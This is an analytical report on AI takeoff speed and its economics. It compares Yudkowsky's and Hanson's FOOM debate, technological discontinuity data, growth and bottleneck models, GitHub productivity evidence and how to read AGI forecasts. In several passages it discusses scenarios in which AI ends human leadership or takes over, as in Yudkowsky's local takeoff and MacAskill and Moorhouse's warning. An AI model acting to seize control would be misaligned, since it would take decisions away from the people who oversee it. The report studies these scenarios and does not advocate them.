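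They disagreed less about whether the economy would eventually grow very fast. Hanson had predicted that it could come to double in anywhere from a month to a year. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in something like an hour, far faster than rival teams could react.

Hanson's main argument is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who realised in the early 1960s that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. If a small group with a head start could get far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to build better ones, Engelbart's team was an excellent candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, while its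 ideas spread to others.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Information leaks and shared technical standards keep competitors close, and a design that depends on a few crucial choices lets one pull away. Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) adds that very large single advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A local takeoff seems to need all three. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. But a reader replied that the first two go together, since an AI that could improve itself would probably also progress in large jumps. If so, the combined chance would be higher.

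Yudkowsky's main argument is that an AI could reinvest its gains in more hardware and better algorithms for itself. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger brain or speed up their neurons. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this as a sign that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve, though he calls that version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

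Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show why delays matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to decay. If the same ratio had held without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might find improvements it can make almost at once, without waiting for a new chip factory. A forecaster who knew only how fast the economy had reinvested its gains would then badly underestimate the AI's pace. The analogy explains how a small difference in conditions could have a very large effect, but it isn't evidence that such improvements are available to AI.

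### What later AI development has shown

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what had happened by about 2023 and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Computing power turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky had expected. One reader notes that Yudkowsky had thought a human-level mind could run on a home computer from 2008. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the older picture as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Today's systems instead took years of very large training runs at several competing companies.

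Hanson made mistakes too. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, whereas modern systems learn from enormous amounts of data with fairly general methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that Hanson expected the first AIs to be copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

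Readers of the retrospective also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's predictions were more accurate. Some count the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as the kind of simple, powerful insight that Yudkowsky expected. Others see the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as hundreds of small improvements, as Hanson would have predicted.

None of this tests the central claim, which is about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI. That feedback is apparently not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Yudkowsky has also changed his argument since 2008. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks ordinary improvement by people may produce large enough jumps before self-improvement matters. The gradual progress so far is good evidence that a small team won't surprise the world, but weaker evidence about how a leading company's systems will behave once they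 surpass people.

Christiano has since become the main defender of the gradual view. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky accepts that precursors come first but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of its effect on the environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance.

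Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can. Current experience partly supports him, because AI well short of superintelligence already writes most of the code at a leading AI company. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who expects some earlier systems to be useful but not to transform the economy before a more general system arrives.

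### How often technology has jumped

Counting abrupt advances in other technologies is one way to judge how surprising an abrupt advance in AI would be. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, does this for 38 trends. It extends each trend from its past values and measures how many years early each new value arrived. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new value arrived 95 years early.

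A jump of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate and a longer one as large. Each jump was also judged robust if it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Large jumps | 39 |
| Events behind the 88 jumps | 63 |
| Events behind jumps that were both large and robust | 10 |

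The ten events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives had ranged from about half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large and robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, it suggests assuming that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

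The two AI trends in the study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although the researchers had just two years of earlier data for comparison. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is always smooth, and neither measures general capability.

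The size of some jumps also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the earlier sizes fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. An AI result could also break an exponential trend but fall close to a hyperbolic one, so anyone who claims a discontinuity should say which curve they extended.

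Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can cause a jump. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but none had enough range to cross the Atlantic. When one crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Similarly, an AI that can do 95% of a job might save little labour if people have to stay for the rest, but a great deal once it can do everything. This supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects. It also suggests tracking the underlying improvement, as observers could have done before 1919 by measuring the range of planes.

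Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden AI advance would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Can anyone foresee the outcome?

The fourth question returns to Vinge's unpredictability thesis, the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict the future after superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

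The chess example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. A beginner who plays Deep Blue can't predict most of its moves but can be almost certain of losing. The beginner can also predict some moves, such as those the rules force.

The prediction relies on knowing Deep Blue's goal. Chess has a fixed goal, and the programmers built the machine to pursue it. If nobody knows a superintelligent system's goal, the comparison supports only the prediction that the system will probably achieve its goal, whatever it is, when people oppose it. Even that assumes the system's advantage carries over to the contest in question. A chess computer can't win once it has been checkmated, and a superintelligent system would still have to obey the laws of physics.

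A weaker version of Vinge's thesis is still defensible. Detailed forecasts of inventions, institutions or daily life after such a transition would probably be useless, but forecasts about who holds power or which physical limits still apply could be reasonable. How predictable the outcome is also depends on who is predicting it and when. In a slow transition, people might find the outcome much easier to foresee halfway through than at the start, even if a sudden transition would have ended in the same place.

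### What "singular" adds to "fast"

A fast transition need not be singular. The claim that a transition is singular adds three conditions:

- There is one period that divides history, rather than a series of comparable periods.
- The break lasts.
- Afterwards, human affairs do not continue in their ordinary form.

The Egyptian pyramids were a sudden advance without a lasting change of pace. The height of the tallest human structure rose from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres, with most of the increase coming within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Farming and industry each brought a lasting increase in growth rates. An AI transition that only raised growth again would be at least the third such change. To be singular as this report uses the word, it would also have to end human leadership, which neither farming nor industry did.

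A singularity could also be slow. If superintelligent systems gradually took over all important decisions between 2030 and 2080, without a sudden jump in any measure, those fifty years would still separate a human-led past from a different kind of future. A "gentle" singularity is therefore coherent if "gentle" means only gradual or peaceful.

Altman's version gives up speed, and it also weakens the third condition if wonders become routine. If the singularity happens "bit by bit", it is hard to identify the one period that the first condition requires. His version still predicts very large and lasting change, but people could say the same about electricity. To claim a singular transition, he would have to give approximate dates for the period and say which activities people lead today but would no longer lead afterwards.

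## What follows from what: capability, acceleration and transition

People often move from one of the three claims about AI to another without giving a reason. "This system is an AGI, so the economy is about to take off" leaves out a premise, and so does "Progress is speeding up, so the human era is nearly over." A reader can find the missing premise by accepting the first half of the sentence, imagining a world in which the second half is false, and asking what makes it false. An AGI might cost more per hour than the people it could replace, or the law might keep it out of hospitals and courts. The speaker needs a premise that rules out such obstacles.

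Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a good example in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If AI makes software engineers ten times as productive, companies will need a tenth as many only if the world wants a fixed amount of software. Narayanan says that earlier waves of programming tools each raised productivity nearly tenfold, yet employment in the field grew by a factor of roughly 10,000. These numbers are loose, and past demand doesn't guarantee future demand, but anyone who predicts layoffs has to explain why demand would stop growing this time.

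### The chain of premises

The full argument runs from general capability to automated research, then to faster technical progress, faster economic change and finally a lasting transition.

| Step | Premise it needs | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From general capability to automated research | The system can do research from start to finish, reliably and cheaply enough to replace researchers | It answers hard questions but chooses poor projects, or people have to check everything it does |
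| From automated research to faster technical progress | Research is mainly short of thinking, and extra thinking outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas | Experiments, chips or clinical trials set the pace |
| From faster technical progress to faster economic change | Firms turn discoveries into products, people adopt them, and the work AI can't do doesn't hold back the rest | Organisations take decades to change |
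| From faster economic change to a lasting transition | The change persists, and people stop leading | Growth levels off with people still in charge |

Whether general capability includes research depends partly on the definition of AGI, but reliability is a separate difficulty. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, in which case a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, in which case somebody has to check all its work.

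People who argue that AI will speed up technical progress often switch from AI research to research in general without saying so. AI research happens mostly on computers, but new medical treatments, in Narayanan's example, often need trials with thousands of people that last 10 to 15 years. AI could therefore speed up AI research enormously and medicine only a little. He adds that self-improvement might make AI faster and cheaper without making it more creative, because creativity is hard to test. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically useful AI and superintelligence as four dimensions of progress, none of which implies another.

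Economic evidence is least useful for judging the last step, because output statistics don't show who makes the decisions. Humans stayed in charge when farming and industry raised growth, and in Yudkowsky's scenario an AI ends human leadership without first speeding up the economy.

Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the one before, should put the whole chain at about 41%. Their probability of a transition could be higher, since other routes might lead to one. The chain also doesn't work in reverse. Ordinary growth figures, like real interest rates, are little help in judging whether an AGI exists.

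### How the ideas come apart

The future we get depends on which link between capability, acceleration and transition fails. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect very capable AI to change the economy at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect a burst of progress that eventually levels off. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could automate AI development without any one system being a general agent.

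| Combination | How it could happen | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| General AI with ordinary growth | Capable systems exist, but firms take decades to reorganise around them | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| Acceleration through many narrow systems | Specialised tools speed up one field after another | Drexler, for AI development |
| A fast transition that later levels off | Feedback speeds up progress until it meets limits in algorithms, hardware or resources | MacAskill and Moorhouse; Ord, as one possible path |
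| A superintelligent future reached slowly | AI passes people in one field after another over generations, with no jump in growth | Nobody at length; Bostrom's "slow takeoff" describes it |

The term "ordinary growth" could mislead when applied to Kapoor and Narayanan, who compare AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution and so expect large changes spread over decades. They also doubt that AGI is a useful threshold, and think that if someone built it, people might not know even afterwards.

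AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best single example of a narrow system accelerating research. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods, at their current rate, would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one. They acknowledge that a predicted shape leaves out details that drug developers need. AlphaFold was also a single advance in one field, and a general acceleration would need many such systems, arriving at an increasing rate.

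No one clearly argues for the slow route. Altman's gentle singularity is similar in mood, but he expects superintelligence soon. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that Narayanan's view leads there. People moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and the post asks what they would do once machines took over brain work too. Narayanan answers that knowledge workers will become more like crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but stay in control. If so, even a complete change in how people work would not be a singular transition.

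### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by imagining that the technical progress of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think AI will probably speed up progress by about this much, starting soon after it matches human researchers.

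They get there by comparing the growth of AI's research effort with that of people.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold |
| Both together ("effective training compute") | More than 10-fold |
| Computing power for running AI systems | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold |
| Human research effort | About 4% |

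The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every improvement to run more copies of AI at the same level of ability. A tenfold gain in efficiency and 2.5 times as much computing power would then support 25 times as many copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates growth, because developers could make the systems smarter instead.

The tenfold efficiency gain fits the price data, since the cost of a given level of performance fell about 500-fold in under three years. But a footnote in the paper implies that running costs fall only with the square root of effective training compute. In that case, the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year. The conclusion still holds, because the paper's conservative scenario assumes only fivefold growth.

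They also describe AI effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly rises of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings, the ratio is roughly 80, since AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort about once in 18 years. The gap is enormous by either measure, but the 600 figure depends on comparing yearly percentage growth.

To work out how much extra effort a century in a decade would take, they use the Jones equation that Ord used for AI software, here applied to technology as a whole:

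growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort and α is a constant, while A, λ and β mean the same as before. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so ideas get harder to find quite quickly. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.
2. To reach ten times that pace at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
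3. To hold that pace for ten years, effort has to keep growing by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29.
4. Together these make an increase of about 620-fold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required increase up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In the decade after AI effort matches human effort, it grows ten-million-fold in their conservative scenario and a hundred-trillion-fold in their aggressive one, both far more than required. (Their recap gives the conservative figure as ten-billion-fold, but the table it summarises gives ten-million-fold.)

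The conservative scenario assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that no software feedback loop has started, so it doesn't rely on self-sustaining AI research. With the values of λ and β used, the returns to research for technology as a whole are about 0.31, well below the threshold of 1. The burst of progress comes from an enormous increase in research effort, and it would fade once that effort stopped growing. Somebody can therefore accept a century of technological progress in a decade and reject both an intelligence explosion and a mathematical singularity.

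The argument depends on AI matching people at nearly all the thinking involved in research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades and possible within years. They cited a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do, and METR's later estimates are shorter. The argument also depends on developers continuing to scale up without an agreement to slow down, and on extra thinking making up for a shortage of physical inputs.

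They give three replies to the worry about physical inputs. First, overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Second, researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Third, AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years in one subject while being expert in many others. The first reply is the weakest, as they partly concede in a footnote to the paper. When productivity rises sharply in one part of the economy, that part can shrink as a share of the total, so a simple average can mislead.

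### Diffusion at human speed

Kapoor and Narayanan place the delay later in the process. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They describe four stages: new capabilities, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and habits change. They expect adaptation to take decades, and in his July 2026 keynote Narayanan said it had not really started even in software engineering.

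His precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners at first swapped their steam engines for electric generators but kept the same layout of belts and gears, with disappointing results. The large gains came about 40 years later, after firms had rebuilt factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Electricity companies could not have made these changes for them, however good their generators were.

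Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Because a change to the product removed much of the delay, the low figure is weaker evidence of slow human habits than it looks.

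They also separate an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on access to money, machinery and permission as well as on ability. Redesigning the system doesn't by itself provide that access, so they deny that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. Narayanan likewise said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a future discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement.

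The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research. A hospital may need years to approve a new tool, while an AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training. Anthropic, for instance, already has AI write most of its code. AI can therefore spread slowly through most of the economy even if it is adopted quickly in AI research, where the feedback would begin.

| Step | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Kapoor and Narayanan |
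|---|---|---|
| To automated research | Likely within two decades, perhaps within years | Much further off, but their case doesn't depend on it |
| To faster technical progress | A century in a decade is more likely than not | Disputed: experiments, trials and other outside limits remain |
| To faster economic change | Robots that build robots could make industry double within years or months | Disputed most strongly: adaptation takes decades |
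| To a lasting transition | Rushed decisions could be hard to reverse, and AI or a small group of people might take over | Disputed: people can keep control of capable systems |

The two sides agree on more than the table suggests, since both think human institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the weeks that American regulators took to meet about a COVID vaccine after its trial results came out. They see this slowness as a danger because people would have too little time to make decisions about new weapons and new forms of power, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan see it as a brake that gives people time.

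Both can be right about different technologies. A new drug helps nobody until regulators, doctors and insurers accept it, but a computer virus needs no such acceptance. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so they base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of jobs but not their account of risk, which is consistent because the two arguments share few premises. Slow adoption in offices is therefore good evidence about wages and output but little evidence about sabotage.

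Competition between countries could also keep slow institutions from holding back growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. This suggests that the slowest institutions will matter less than the average ones, at least where production can move abroad.

### The bottleneck calculation

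Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours go 100 times faster but does nothing for the other 20. The 80 hours shrink to 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 hours and goes about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times faster. A tenfold speed-up, which would fit a century of progress into a decade, requires the unchanged part to be less than 10% of the original work.

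This assumes that the project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Often people can do more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. The σ in Tadepalli's model, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, measures this flexibility and is 0 when the proportions are fixed. If people can move freely between the two kinds of work, total output rises by a factor of

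(0.8 × m^(σ−1) + 0.2)^(1/(σ−1))

where m is how much faster AI makes its part. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes m^0.8.

| σ | AI's part goes 100 times faster | AI's part goes a million times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 63,000 | None |
| 2 | 80 | 800,000 | None |

There is a ceiling only when the value is below 1, and in that case making AI faster soon stops helping. Much of the dispute over explosive growth is about which of these rows describes the economy.

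Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued for a ceiling in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Demirer, Musolff and Yang summarise the result in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), completely automating some tasks brings only finite gains if the automated and unautomated tasks are complements (σ below 1). As in Nordhaus's analysis, the cheaper tasks then take up a shrinking share of spending. American farming, for example, became vastly more productive and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's GDP, so even large productivity gains there would barely affect total growth.

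MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the ceiling through their choice of formula. When they add physical inputs to their model of research, they combine them with thinking at an elasticity of exactly 1 and give thinking a weight of 70%. Ten million times as much thinking with the same laboratories then produces about 80,000 times as much research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, it would produce only 3.3 times as much, because laboratories can't switch to other work as people can. That is far short of the 21.5-fold increase they need.

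The comparison is a little unfair to them, since they also expect the stock of laboratories and robots to grow. But it shows how much the prediction of a century of progress in a decade depends on a number they assume rather than estimate. They acknowledge a similar problem in a footnote. If the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort gives productivity growth of about 20% a year, not far above their target of 15%. They accept that the case is then no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

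In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the case for "explosive" growth, by which they mean about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. Their central argument is that AI could remove the limit that labour places on growth. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not to produce more workers on demand, so machines eventually outnumber the people available to run them. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can build workers too. Doubling all the inputs then doubles output. With better technology, output more than doubles, leaving more to invest in the next round.

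MacAskill and Moorhouse give numbers for such a loop in manufacturing. Suppose automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so. Their number then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They also consider a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of a person paid $50,000 a year. After running costs, it pays for itself in about six months. That estimate uses today's wages, but wages for such work would fall as robots became common, so the payback time would lengthen.

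Aghion, Jones and Jones do not rule out this outcome. Their ceiling exists only while people still do some essential work, and it rises as that work shrinks, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If the human share in the 80/20 example halved every year, the ceiling would double every year and growth could be very fast while that lasted. Whether growth will be explosive therefore can't be settled just by claiming that there will always be bottlenecks or that AI will do nearly everything. Both sides need to estimate how fast the remaining human work will shrink.

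Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not yet justified. That seems about right. Explosive growth does follow from the argument's premises, but those premises include people letting machines do work such as nursing, plumbing and jury service.

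### Code written and software used

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. Three generations of tools came out during the study period: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

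| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage towards the user. Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which is well within the range where human effort puts a ceiling on output.

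The simple bottleneck calculation gives a similar answer. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it. If AI made coding and debugging instantaneous, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. The observed rise in releases is a little smaller, as one would expect if some of the extra code needs extra checking.

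Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fails to find even a modest audience. The data don't yet show whether this is because many of them are poor or because people take time to discover good ones. Slow discovery would be a delay in diffusion, which would support Kapoor and Narayanan. If the apps are poor, AI has added apps that few people wanted, and their use won't rise with time.

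Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not have removed every difference between adopters and others. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be largest. The elasticity describes software production with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

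The bottleneck may also ease. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. If newer agents can review and test code well enough that people stop checking it, releases should begin to catch up with commits. If the gap is still as wide after several more generations of models, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy will look considerably stronger, but that wouldn't settle how fast AI research can go inside the companies that build the models.

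## How to read forecasts and opinion polls

Forecasts of roughly human-level AI published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098. People often quote the dates as rival answers to one question, but the forecasters were mostly answering different questions. Before comparing two dates, a reader should take these steps:

1. Find the exact question, including any definition that respondents saw.
2. Decide whether it is about a level of capability, the speed of progress or a transition.
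3. Note the conditions, such as "if nobody deliberately slows development".
4. Check who answered, and when.

### Six dates for six questions

The table below applies these steps to six forecasts. Two are combined forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, as they stood on 26 July 2026. One comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

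The fourth is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives the views of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. The last two are from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They appear in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

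| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes four set tests, including a Turing test and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
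| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible (made explicit in August) | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April) |
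| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

All six forecasts are about a level of capability, and none gives a date for runaway progress or the end of human leadership. The full title of the November post says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, but that prediction also assumes that AI able to replace human researchers would make progress accelerate and keep accelerating.

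The Metaculus questions show why a question's exact criteria matter. To count as "weakly general", a single system has to pass a Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. Over the next eleven months it moved 16 months later, to August 2028, even though AI improved quickly in that time. One likely reason is that AI companies have little to gain from running their best model through these particular tests.

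Metaculus' harder question was previously called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its median forecast has hardly moved. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of such pages.

Forecasts for different milestones don't always fit together, even on one website. At an earlier date, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and the first superintelligent AI about 42 months later, around April 2031. But they didn't expect the first general AI until July 2032. Together, these dates imply that superintelligence would arrive 15 months before general AI. Any given forecaster may not have believed this, because the questions have different tests and probably different forecasters, but placing the three dates on one timeline would be a mistake.

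The Forecasting Research Institute's date depends on two conditions that are easy to miss. Panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. The 2050 date also covers only the futures in which this happens before 2100, and the median expert thinks that 80% likely. Within those futures, the experts' medians give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so without the condition the median would be about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians of separate answers.)

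Forecasts can use the same term for different things. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "high-level machine intelligence", 12 years before AI Impacts' date for the same term. But it defines the term as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work and cost.

Prediction markets have the same problem. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve to yes only if weak AGI existed and "industry experts" agreed on it. Its price at one point implied a 29% chance. One trader refused to bet because the rule didn't specify which experts, and also thought industry experts would be biased. When a rule is this unclear, the price partly reflects how traders expect the market's creator to interpret it.

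### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

To see what causes a gap between two dates, we can look for pairs of forecasts that differ in only one respect.

| Comparison | What differs | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024: every task (2042) and every occupation (2098) | Wording | 56 years |
| Metaculus, 2026: weakly general (2028) and general (2032) | Required tests | 4 years |
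| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI: superforecasters (2047) and experts (2050) | People | 3 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour software tasks: superforecasters (2028), experts (2030) and the public (2037) | People | Up to 9 years |
| "High-level machine intelligence": AI Futures Project's survey (2030) and AI Impacts (2042) | Wording, people and date of survey | 12 years |

In these comparisons, differences in wording produce by far the largest gap, while experts and superforecasters give similar answers to the same question. The effects of wording and of who answered can't be separated exactly, because no single group has answered all six questions in the first table.

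Forecasters within each group also disagree a great deal, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the Institute's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the experts estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Everyone answered the same question, so differing definitions can explain little of that gap.

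### Every task and every occupation

The 56-year gap is the best evidence of how much wording matters. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was far later.

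| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |
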